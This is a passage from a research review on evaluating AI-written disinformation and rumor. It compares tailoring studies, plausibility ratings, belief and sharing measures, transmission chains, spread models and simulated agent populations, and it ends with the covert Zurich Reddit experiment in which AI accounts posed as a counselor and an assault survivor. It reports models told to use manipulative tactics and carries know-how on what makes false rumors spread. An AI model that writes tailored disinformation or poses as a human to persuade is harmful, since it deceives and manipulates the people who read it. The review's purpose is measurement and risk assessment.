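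The strongest predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so personalization added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one test, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive, so the drop in accuracy doesn't mean that false claims persuade better. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of good facts as it tries to supply more.

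The 0.43 figure could understate the value of fitting an argument to a person, for two reasons. A model without a profile could still learn about the participant over several turns of conversation, so the unpersonalized condition probably included some tailoring. The models are also old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the large earlier studies stop at GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta. Newer models may judge their audiences better, but they may also write better untailored arguments, so the tailoring effect would grow only if the first improvement were larger.

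### What later studies add

Research from 2026 has tested new forms of personalization more than it has repeated old experiments. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied AI advice that connected its argument to the participant's own circumstances. People who received this advice revised their rankings more often and moved closer to the AI's ranking. They felt more influenced, but their other ratings of the AI hardly changed. The argument was already persuasive without personalization, and personalization made it more persuasive.

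*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cannot show whether tailoring helps, because every persuasive text was personalized and the control group read neutral texts. The experiment can compare models with one another, but any effect over the control group combines the effects of persuasion and personalization. Reviews of the evidence in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describe the findings as mixed.

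### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once we compare what the studies measured.

| Study | Basis of tailoring | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Incorrectly tailored message | Attitude | +1.71 points, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Untailored message | Attitude | −1.37 points, not significant |
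| Simchon and colleagues | Personality trait | Ads that matched less well | Rated persuasiveness | Small advantage in three of four studies |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and politics | GPT-4 without the data | Attitude | +48.7% odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Own opinion, demographics and politics | Same models without the data | Attitude | +0.43 points |

Even within one experiment, the estimated effect of tailoring can switch between positive and negative depending on the comparison, as the first two rows show. A poorly matched message can put people off, so a well-matched one may work better than that but no better than a good message written for everyone. Simchon and colleagues compared better matches with worse ones, which favors tailoring. The "levers" experiments were a harder test because they compared personalized conversations with unpersonalized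 ones.

The studies also measure different outcomes. A person can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their mind. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, people changed their minds without rating the source more highly. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

Chance probably accounts for some of the rest. Under the assumptions used for Marlbeck, testers would need about 76,000 people per condition to reliably detect an effect of 0.43 points, or fewer if they also measured opinions beforehand. A study with 150 people per condition can easily miss such an effect, or find a much larger one by chance. Most likely, personalizing an argument on a fixed political issue usually helps a little, and helps more on some issues.

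### From political arguments to a local grievance

None of these experiments tested tailoring messages to grievances. The "levers" experiments came closest when they gave the model a participant's own explanation of an opinion, which might have mentioned a current worry. The gain was still below 1 point. This is some evidence against a large benefit from knowing what troubles a person, at least when the subject of the message is already chosen.

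An operator who exploits a grievance chooses the subject deliberately, whereas the "levers" experiments assigned issues at random. When the researchers drew topics from the polling company YouGov, they also removed those too specific to Britain to make sense elsewhere. They would probably have removed a dispute over one town's hospital. Since a subject's importance affects how much a rumor about it spreads, choosing the hospital dispute over a subject nobody cares about could matter far more than adjusting the argument to each reader.

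Local knowledge could also make tailoring backfire. People who care most about the ward are likely to know who runs it and what the hospital has announced, so they may catch an error that readers elsewhere would miss. Adding local detail to make a rumor convincing also gives them more to check. The political experiments provide little evidence about this because they mostly measured opinions on policy, where a reader often can't show that the message is wrong. They also provide little evidence about other countries. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier research concentrated on public policy and on American and British participants.

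A test of grievance tailoring would therefore need three texts for each town: one fitted closely to the local dispute, a plain one on the same subject, and one about another town's worry. The gap between the last two would show how much the subject matters. With 3,500 readers for each text, the test would take 10,500 people. Recruiting them all in Marlbeck would be unwise, because showing a false text to thousands of residents could start the rumor. Testers could instead recruit 105 people in each of 100 towns and tell every participant at the end that the text was false. Using 100 sets of texts would also prevent one unusually good or bad text from deciding the result.

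## What plausibility ratings measure and what they miss

An experiment with 10,500 readers is expensive, so researchers often ask a few hundred people to judge a model's texts instead. A plausibility rating is a participant's judgment of how believable a text seems. In other studies, participants guess whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Neither question measures whether people come to believe the claim or act on it, so high scores don't establish that AI-written disinformation works.

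### Four outcomes

Suppose a model writes a false item about Marlbeck's maternity ward. "It works" could mean any of four things:

- Human-likeness: readers think a person wrote it.
- Plausibility: readers say the claim seems believable.
- Belief: more readers think the claim is true than in a comparable group that did not read it.
- Behavior: readers do something because of it, such as signing a petition or booking at another hospital.

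A text can be plausible in one way and not in another. A reader may be sure that a neighbor wrote a post and equally sure that the neighbor is wrong. Readers may also notice flaws in a text and still believe it. In early tests, they noticed grammatical and factual errors in AI-written news stories but still found the stories authentic and believable, according to Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*.

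### What the rating studies found

That early work used GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments with news stories the model generated. They recruited at least some of their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks (*Appendix*, 2020). People largely couldn't tell the machine's text from a journalist's, and their party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, but reading the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy. High credibility scores are therefore compatible with almost no persuasion. Some participants may still have believed the stories, because a person can accept a reported event and keep the same opinion about policy.

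In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 participants to judge whether tweets were true and, separately, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. Half the tweets came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Participants did no better than chance at identifying who wrote the tweets, but they recognized 92% of the false tweets by people and 89% of those by GPT-3. The claim that GPT-3 "disinforms" better is based on this gap of 3 percentage points. With only 55 false tweets from each source, a few unusually obvious human-written falsehoods could account for it.

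The best-known rating study of local disinformation is DisElect, reported in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). The study first tested whether 13 models would comply with 2,200 requests about British voting rules and members of Parliament (MPs). Only three models refused more than 10% of the requests in any category, and two of those three also refused some harmless election questions. All three refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one.

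The researchers then ran three experiments with 780 people each. Every participant saw texts from one model mixed with an equal number of human-written texts, and labeled each as human or AI. The texts included openings of news articles, account profiles, posts and replies. On average, people labeled the texts of nine of the 13 models as human more than half the time. Meta's Llama 3 scored highest at 62%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%, and newer models generally did better than older ones. In both experiments about an MP, these two models' texts passed as human more often than the human-written texts did. But members of another research team wrote the human texts, and they may write less convincing posts than experienced propagandists or local residents. Williams and colleagues did not ask participants whether the claims were believable.

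Studies published in 2026 have improved the questions they ask participants more than they have updated the models they test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for a person's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments on separate scales for authorship and authenticity, using six models no newer than GPT-4o. They found no significant difference between the authorship scores of machine and human texts. However, machines wrote about 98% of the texts, which left roughly 46 judgments of human writing, enough to reliably detect only a fairly large difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The reported figures are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each rated at least five texts would have produced more than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318.

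Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked 749 American adults to rate the plausibility of 20 claims each from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written the false claims, and the true ones concerned the same recent events. Untrained participants would have rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one 76% of the time, where 50% is chance. GPT-4o's false claims were therefore noticeably less plausible than the true ones, even though people often can't tell that GPT-4o wrote a text. Current models may well write more plausible false claims.

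### Raters who live somewhere else

Most of these participants had no connection to the places in the texts, and averaging their ratings can hide what matters most, which is how plausible a tailored rumor seems to the people it targets. Suppose 100 people, 10 of them from the Marlbeck ward, rate the plausibility of two false items about the ward from 1 to 7.

| | Marlbeck (10 people) | Elsewhere (90 people) | Average of all 100 |
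|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Text B | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Text A refers to a local dispute that outsiders don't understand. Text B reads smoothly but puts the hospital on the wrong side of town. Residents find A convincing and B absurd, but both texts get the same average rating from a national panel. In a panel of 1,000, one resident's answer would change the average by less than 0.01.

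An average can also mislead when residents of the same town disagree. A text's mean rating is 4 if every resident rates it 4, but also if half rate it 1 and half rate it 7, and only in the second case has the text convinced anyone.

DisElect provides some evidence that local knowledge matters. In the third experiment, people living in London judged texts about a false change to the date of local elections. Averaged across models, they labeled 44% of the AI texts as human, compared with 53% and 48% in the two MP experiments, whose participants came from across the UK. Ten of the 13 models had their worst result in London. Residents may be better at spotting text that gets their city slightly wrong, or the models may write worse about voting arrangements than about scandals. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because the subject and the raters changed together. Having people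 in Manchester judge the same London texts would help separate the two.

### Attention and suspicion

A paid rater has to read every item, whereas someone scrolling through a feed skips most of them. Spitale and colleagues' participants spent between 20 and 29 seconds on an average tweet. In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a study of 504 people, participants judged whether a text was real or fake with 67.3% accuracy when they took 34 seconds or less and 74.1% accuracy when they took longer. This suggests that hurried readers are easier to fool than raters. But readers who scroll past a rumor aren't fooled by it, so ratings from people who must read every item could overestimate or underestimate a rumor's effect in a feed.

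Testers who give each rater 30 items may also get different scores from testers who give each rater five. In the same study, accuracy at recognizing fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten texts to 60.9% over the 21st to 30th. However, only people who kept going reached those later texts, and Loth and colleagues did not adjust for who had dropped out.

Participants also try to guess how the experiment is set up. In DisElect, the more often people labeled a model's texts as human, the less often they labeled the human-written texts as human, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two rates. Williams and colleagues think participants probably expected about half the items to come from AI. If so, someone who has already labeled many items "human" starts looking for AI-written ones, and each text's score depends on the others in the set. The researchers also told participants beforehand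 that the content was fictional. This was ethically sensible, but it meant the study could not test whether people would believe the content.

A quiz about disinformation can make people suspicious of every item. Spitale and colleagues' participants wrongly rejected 22% of true tweets but wrongly accepted 9% of false ones, though some of the true tweets may have been rejected because they were unclear. To measure the effect of suspicion, a tester could tell half the raters that some items are false, tell the other half that the survey is about local news, and compare their ratings of the same texts. The tester would have to tell the second group at the end that some items were false.

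### Answers that people don't mean

Some participants click at random to finish quickly, which matters most when few people believe a claim. Suppose 2% of residents believe a rumor and 5% of a panel choose "true" or "false" at random. The survey will report

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%

which is more than double the real figure. Researchers try to screen these people out. Spitale and colleagues dropped 15 people who had answered too fast, along with 157 incomplete responses, and Williams and colleagues replaced participants who failed attention checks. In an experiment with a control group, random answers appear equally in both groups and mostly cancel out. A rating study without one has no such protection.

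Attention checks do not catch people who read carefully and then give an answer they don't mean. Someone who is furious with the council can rate an attack on it 7 out of 7 to express anger, or for fun. Petersen and colleagues' work on the "need for chaos" suggests that amusement and hostility motivate some of the people who say they would share political rumors. Putting money at stake is a partial remedy, because fewer people will give up money for a claim they only enjoy.

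### The wrong moment, and nobody to ask

The false name in Southport circulated for less than a day before the police denied it. A panel recruited the following week would have rated the claim after many of its members had learned it was false and after the urgent need for an answer had passed. False claims about most of the topics Spitale and colleagues tested had been publicly debunked for years, which may explain why participants recognized so many of the falsehoods. A low rating for an old claim is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a new one.

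Guo and colleagues found that familiarity with a topic can change the result of an experiment. They taught some participants about common persuasion techniques and measured how much more believable those people found true claims than false ones. The training widened this gap by 0.42 points on the 7-point scale for unfamiliar topics, but by only 0.04 for familiar ones. People become more familiar with an event as the news covers it, so the same experiment might produce different results a few days apart. None of these researchers tested this directly by having people rate the same rumor both during an event and after it.

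A rater also judges a rumor alone, whereas a resident of Marlbeck could ask a cousin who works at the hospital or see forty neighbors agreeing under the post. Loth and colleagues list endorsements from other people and pressure to share among the things their study left out. Social contact could strengthen or weaken a rumor. In Jaeger, Anthony and Rosnow's classroom experiment, students repeated a rumor less when they had heard someone dispute it. DisElect included AI-written replies because fake agreement can make a claim look popular, but participants labeled each reply as human or AI, so the experiment could not show whether the replies made the original claim more convincing. Whether people pass a rumor on has to be measured separately.

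### Judge models in place of people

Rating thousands of texts takes people a long time, so many researchers use a judge model. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), people and models decided whether groups of texts expressed a disinformation narrative. Corrected for chance, the models agreed with people (0.53–0.64) about as much as people agreed with each other (0.50–0.58). But two sets of model judges agreed with each other more closely (0.76–0.83), so they shared some tendencies that people lacked. Adding more judge models would make the score more stable without bringing it closer to human opinion.

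How well judges match people also depends on the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.575 for generated images, but only 0.171 for outreach messages. A tester can't assume that a judge validated on another kind of text works on rumors.

Guo and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison. They had people and GPT-4o-mini, which answered in the role of American adults, rate the same claims on the same 7-point scale. Their training widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points for the simulated adults and by a statistically insignificant 0.23 points for real ones, so the simulation overestimated the benefit more than fivefold. The model also rated true claims as more believable after the training, while people's ratings of true claims did not change.

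A plausibility filter can select accurate texts instead of disinformation, because accurate statements are often plausible. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to write misleading narratives and used GPT-4o-mini to keep those that seemed credible and worth sharing. Two people checked 150 of the accepted texts and classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. Human raters trusted the accepted texts only 0.287 points more than the rejected ones on a 5-point scale. A high plausibility score may therefore mean that the model failed to write disinformation, so testers need to check that each text is false before they count its plausibility as a success.

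### Measuring belief and behavior directly

In a study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind went beyond ratings by measuring whether people's opinions changed. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India for experiments on public policy, finance and health. Each person gave an opinion from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or turning over a set of information cards. The cards were the control condition and favored one side, as the model did.

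The researchers then offered people the chance to act. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on the investments they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, investments and supplements were invented, as participants learned at the end.

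The table compares the two versions of the model with the cards. The "manipulative" version was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear. The "hidden goal" version was told only to argue for a given side and not to deceive.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Changed sides | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |
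| Finance | Both beat the cards, manipulative version most | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | Both beat the cards |
| Health | Hidden-goal version did worse than the cards | Manipulative version beat the other two | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Changes in belief did not always come with changes in behavior. People who talked with the model about policy changed their views and signed petitions more often than those who saw the cards, but did not donate significantly more often. In health, the manipulative version made more people change sides but had no significant effect on what they did. Because the cards were persuasive too, these results measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, not the model's full effect compared with reading nothing.

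Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing views. This is good evidence against using British or American participants to predict responses elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that AI manipulation itself works differently in India, because the comparisons pooled people who had talked with the model and people who had seen the cards, and because the policies differed between countries.

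Using more manipulation did not reliably produce more success. In the policy conversations, the manipulative version used tactics more heavily but had no significant advantage. The direction of the association with belief change also varied by tactic. Turning people against an out-group was associated with more change in belief, but appeals to fear or guilt were not. No tactic was significantly associated with action. A judge that scores rumors by how frightening they are could therefore rank them in the wrong order, though this inference comes from conversations, not posts or articles.

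### Whether ratings can still rank texts

Ratings have the advantage of being cheap, and other researchers can repeat them with the same texts. Raters can also know from the start that the content is false. Guo and colleagues used only simulated raters to judge 2,000 deliberately persuasive falsehoods because they did not think it appropriate to show people that many. Defenders of ratings can concede that a score of 4.6 means little in itself and still argue that, if texts with higher ratings usually change more minds, a developer could use ratings to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

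One objection is that people barely agree about what is persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates picked the same argument as more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs, when coin flips would have matched in about 90. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar rate of 56% between pairs of ordinary participants. But noisy individuals can still produce a reliable average. Suppose each person independently picks the argument that most people would prefer with probability p. Two people then agree with probability

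p² + (1 − p)² = 0.56

which gives p ≈ 0.67. At that rate, the majority of a panel of 25 would pick the generally preferred argument more than 95% of the time. A judge model in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the human majority in 72% of pairs, and did better when it had rated the two arguments far apart. So ratings can probably identify which text people find more persuasive, at least when the difference is large.

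Averaging plausibility ratings reduces random disagreement but doesn't correct an error that most raters share. If a rumor puts a hospital in the wrong place and outsiders don't notice, adding more outsiders won't fix the rating. The text that people call more persuasive also may not be the one that changes their minds.

Researchers could test whether plausibility ratings predict belief by writing 40 texts that promote the same claim. One group of people would rate the texts. A separate group would read one text each, without rating it, and later say whether they believed the claim. The groups should be separate because rating a text may change how someone responds to it. When Kanaan and colleagues stopped asking AI agents to rate false notices before responding to them, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. People may not react the same way, but the risk is easy to avoid.

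The number of readers needed depends on how much the texts differ. This example assumes that their true effects on belief have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier Marlbeck calculation. With 900 readers per text, the standard error of each text's average is 30 / √900 = 1 point, which is small enough to rank most of the texts roughly correctly. The total is then 36,000 readers, or about 18,400 if the researchers also ask for opinions beforehand and those have a correlation of 0.7 with the later answers. Using a true but little-known claim would avoid spreading a falsehood, but the ranking might not carry over to false claims.

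The researchers would then calculate the rank correlation between ratings and effects separately for local raters, outside raters and judge models. If only the local ratings predicted the effects, testers could keep using ratings but would have to recruit raters in the town concerned. If none of the three did, a higher plausibility score for a new model would not be evidence that its rumors would change more minds.

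## Measuring whether people pass a rumor on

A rumor is something people pass on, so a tester has to measure whether people repeat a false item as well as whether they believe it. Suppose an item about Marlbeck's maternity ward convinces half of the 200 people who read it, but none of them mentions it to anyone, so the damage stops at 100 people. Another item convinces only a tenth of its readers, but each of those tells several neighbors, and it may reach most of the town. A test that measures belief alone would rank the first item as more dangerous.

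Belief helps predict whether people will pass a rumor on, but it is not enough on its own. In *Why do people spread false information online?*, the strongest predictor of how likely people said they were to share a false story was whether they thought it was true. But *Trolls, Polls, and False Political Information Online* reports a 2022 survey of 2,001 Americans in which 14% said they share political information they believe is false. Others share before deciding whether a claim is true. Low-income adults in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025) described passing on warnings about scams and physical dangers as a moral duty to protect others, which mattered more to them than being certain the warnings were true.

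### Retelling a story in a chain

The oldest method for studying how people pass on information is the transmission chain, a laboratory version of the telephone game. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described it in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person read a text, such as a Native American folk tale, and wrote it down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from what they already know instead of recalling it exactly. Allport and Postman later adapted the method for their experiments with pictures.

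Researchers now score each retelling against a list of items from the original story. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) ran 360 chains of three British participants each. One story described a disease outbreak at an invented hospital, and its list had nine items, including the names of the disease and the hospital and the number of cases. A retelling that keeps six of the nine scores 67%. Two people independently scored half of the chains and agreed 94% of the time.

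To find out which kinds of content survive, Acerbi wrote two versions of each story that differed in one detail. People retained more of a story when the detail was negative or described a threat, but not when it was disgusting. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, other chain studies have found that people preserve negative information better than positive, social better than nonsocial, and details that fit a stereotype better than those that contradict it. These preferences are modest, however. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, the content of a story and the prestige of its teller together explained only about 11% of the variation in what people recalled.

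Everyone in a chain has to retell the story, so chains don't measure whether people would choose to pass a rumor on. Acerbi therefore asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories online. They preferred the negative version, as in the chains, but the threatening version had no clear advantage. A threat may help people remember a story without making them want to share it. Because Acerbi used only one story for each kind of content, the difference could also come from the particular threat in that story. Still, a tester who wants to know how a frightening rumor would do on social media shouldn't rely on a chain.

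### Chains of language models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT in place of human participants. They asked the model to summarize each story from five earlier experiments, then to summarize its own summary, for three steps. They ran five chains per experiment.

The model favored the same kinds of content as people had. It kept threatening statements about a product at a rate 52 percentage points higher than other statements. The advantage was 32 points for social information, 12 for negative information and 6 for details that fit gender stereotypes. The model mostly turned ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, into bad ones. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single rewrite by a model may be enough to make a story more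 threatening.

This scoring can't detect what a teller adds. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted new material, and found that people invented more of it than ChatGPT did. Missing these additions is a major limitation for studying rumors, because an addition can be what makes a rumor fit its audience, as happened in Southport.

Later work with a newer model suggests a different conclusion. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 steps of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. About 9 of the 26 scored details in a news story about library repairs survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges and quotations disappeared within a few steps, so a tentative claim could become a firm one.

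Emotional posts became milder. After 100 steps, 94% of the angry posts still read as angry and 96% of the anxious ones as anxious, but only 4% of the disgusted ones as disgusted. When the model then had to write the text for a human reader, only 27% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, and most of the rest became hopeful. The two studies used different instructions as well as different models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from progress in training. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites another difference from people, a strong tendency for models to drift toward accurate information. A chain of models might therefore correct a false rumor that a chain of people would keep.

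Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed the rewritten texts to people. Readers rated their likelihood of sharing a cautious text about artificial sweeteners at 3.19 out of 7 for the original and 4.20 for the version produced by the chain of models. They also found the later version more credible, but were no more willing to use sweeteners. Chains of models are good evidence about what happens to a story when websites use AI to rewrite one another's articles, but poor evidence about what residents would do with it.

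### Whether people share what they say they would

The easiest way to measure transmission is to ask people whether they would share a post. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, checked such answers against behavior. They had asked 993 Americans which of a set of real political headlines they would consider sharing, and then counted how often Twitter users had shared each one. Across 68 headlines, the correlation between the two measures was 0.47 (the article's abstract gives 0.44). When the proportion of people willing to share a headline was 17 to 20 percentage points higher, the headline had about ten times as many shares on Twitter.

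That is a good result for a simple question, but willingness accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in shares, measured on a logarithmic scale. The comparison was also between headlines rather than people, so it shows that surveys can identify popular headlines, but not that the individuals who say "yes" are the ones who share. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* tested individuals on a related question, whether they would donate their social media data to researchers. The correlation between their answers and what they did nine months later was 0.28.

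A test of tailoring can rely on stated sharing only if a change to a text that raises stated sharing also raises actual sharing. Mosleh and colleagues warn that their correlation does not establish this. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* cites some encouraging work on a different kind of change, in which asking people to judge a headline's accuracy had similar effects on stated sharing in surveys and on actual sharing in a field experiment on Twitter. Nobody has made this comparison for tailored and untailored rumors.

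People also seem to overstate how much they would share. Acerbi's participants said they would share 27% of the stories anonymously and 18% with friends. But in a study of more than 1,300 people's Facebook activity during the 2016 US election campaign, 91.5% shared no links from a list of fake news sites, according to Discover's *Few Share Fake News; Those Who Do Are Mostly Older Republicans*. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since many of those users may never have come across such a link.

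### What a mock feed adds

A mock social feed comes closer to the real decision to pass a rumor on. *The (Mis)Information Game* (Butler, Lamont and colleagues, 2023) presents a free one that researchers can adapt without programming. Participants scroll through posts and can like, share, flag or comment on them. Researchers choose the posts, the accounts that appear to have written them, and the number of likes each post shows. They can also make a participant's follower count rise or fall after each share, which imitates the social rewards and penalties that a questionnaire leaves out.

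The greatest advantage is probably that people can ignore a post. In the second study of *I Think This News Is Accurate*, 558 participants could scroll past headlines, whereas people in the first study had to answer a question about every one. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* mixed 15 real-world falsehoods that fact-checkers had debunked with 15 legitimate posts. A tester could similarly put one item about the ward among 29 ordinary posts and see if Marlbeck residents single it out.

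However, in most such feeds, nobody receives what participants share. Sharing a rumor therefore doesn't put their friendships at risk, and the tester can't see what a recipient would do. The tester needs a model of the rumor's spread to estimate how far it would travel.

### From one share to a whole town

The classic mathematical model of rumor is the one that Daryl Daley and David Kendall published in 1965. It divides a population into three groups:

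- ignorants, who have not heard the rumor;
- spreaders, who have heard it and are telling others;
- stiflers, who have heard it and no longer tell anyone.

People meet in random pairs. When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader. When a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader decides the rumor is old news and becomes a stifler. When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers.

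Let x be the share of ignorants in the population and y the share of spreaders. In a large population, they change at the rates

dx/dt = −xy

dy/dt = xy − y(1 − x)

In the second equation, the first term counts new spreaders and the second counts spreaders who meet somebody who already knows. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dy/dx = 1/x − 2. If almost everyone starts out ignorant, the solution is

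y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

The rumor ends when no spreaders are left. Setting y to 0 gives x ≈ 0.203, so about 20% of people never hear it. If people meet twice as often, the rumor ends sooner, but the share who never hear it stays the same.

The model explains how a rumor can die out before everyone has heard it, even if nobody denies it. It is much less realistic about how rumors start. Early on, nearly everyone a spreader meets is an ignorant, so the spreader has no reason to stop and almost every rumor takes off, whereas real rumors often go nowhere. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but friends tend to share friends, so they soon run out of people to tell.

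A branching model suits reposts better, because it lets each person pass the claim on once or not at all. If each hearer passes it to m new people on average, and m is below 1, the expected number of people that one start reaches, including the first, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

When m is 0.8, a claim started once reaches 5 people on average. The average rises to 10 when m is 0.9 and to 20 when m is 0.95. If m is above 1, the claim can keep spreading until it runs short of new people.

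A small difference in sharing rates in a laboratory can therefore mean a large difference in reach. Suppose each share puts the claim in front of 10 new people. If 8% of readers share an untailored text about the ward and 9% share a tailored one, then m is 0.8 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and the expected reach doubles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point difference, a tester would need about 12,200 readers for each text. Rates this low are realistic. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), people said they would share an average of 6.8% of posts on one topic and 14.9% on another. If an experiment with 500 readers per text finds "no significant difference", that is almost no evidence against the possibility that tailoring would double a rumor's reach.

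Small differences in sharing are not always cause for alarm. By the same arithmetic, they hardly matter far below the threshold, where a rise in sharing from 1% to 2% increases expected reach only from 1.1 people to 1.25. An operator could also match the benefit of the tailored text by starting the untailored one twice, which may be easier. Mosleh and colleagues' Twitter data also suggest a weaker relationship, with one extra percentage point of willingness to share going with only 12–14% more shares. Measurement error probably makes that figure too low, but it is still much smaller than a doubling.

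Reach also varies widely around its expected value. In this example, 92 of every 100 untailored starts end with the first reader, as do 91 of every 100 tailored ones. The averages of 5 and 10 people come from a few starts that go much further, and the standard deviations are about 30 and 90 people. A tester who watched one real rumor of each kind would learn almost nothing about which text was better.

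### Simulated populations

Some researchers have replaced these equations with language-model agents, each simulating a person in a network. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 100 to 168 people. At each of 500 steps, one agent read its friends' posts, wrote a new one and updated its belief in four absurd rumors, including one about a living dinosaur in a national park.

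The share of agents who came to believe a rumor ranged from 0 to 83%. It was highest when the rumor began with the agents who had the most friends and those agents also posted most often. Rumors also spread further when Hu and colleagues made all the agents more willing to accept and spread them, but that result was close to guaranteed because the instructions set how willing each agent was. The agents rejected some rumors quickly, probably because the model had learned the facts in training. It would not have learned the facts behind a new claim about Marlbeck. Hu and colleagues did not compare any of their results with human data.

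*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, calls the lack of validation a key weakness of the field. A few simulations have done better. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes one whose makers checked both individuals' next actions and the overall pattern against real social media records.

When researchers compare agents with people, they find errors that would directly affect a rumor test. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared simulated respondents with three human surveys and found that the models exaggerated the link between believing a false claim and sharing it. A simulation with this bias would overestimate how much making a rumor more believable increases sharing. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants and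 found that the models failed to reproduce how people changed their minds.

Agents also vary less than people do in most of the studies that have measured this, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. That could ruin the result of a branching process. If 8% of residents would share a post but every simulated resident gives the typical answer, no agent shares it and the rumor appears harmless. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and try out studies, not to replace field experiments. That seems right, because a simulation can show a tester which network or starting point to examine, but not whether a tailored rumor would spread in a real town.

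### The Zurich experiment

Field experiments raise their own problem because they involve real people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that their invented identities included a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. The experiment studied persuasion, not rumor, but rumor researchers had considered a similar method. In 2022, Acerbi suggested having a bot post different versions of a story on real social media to see which ones people shared.

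The forum bans undisclosed AI, and neither its users nor its moderators had agreed to take part. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The researchers answered that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. But the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that its ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

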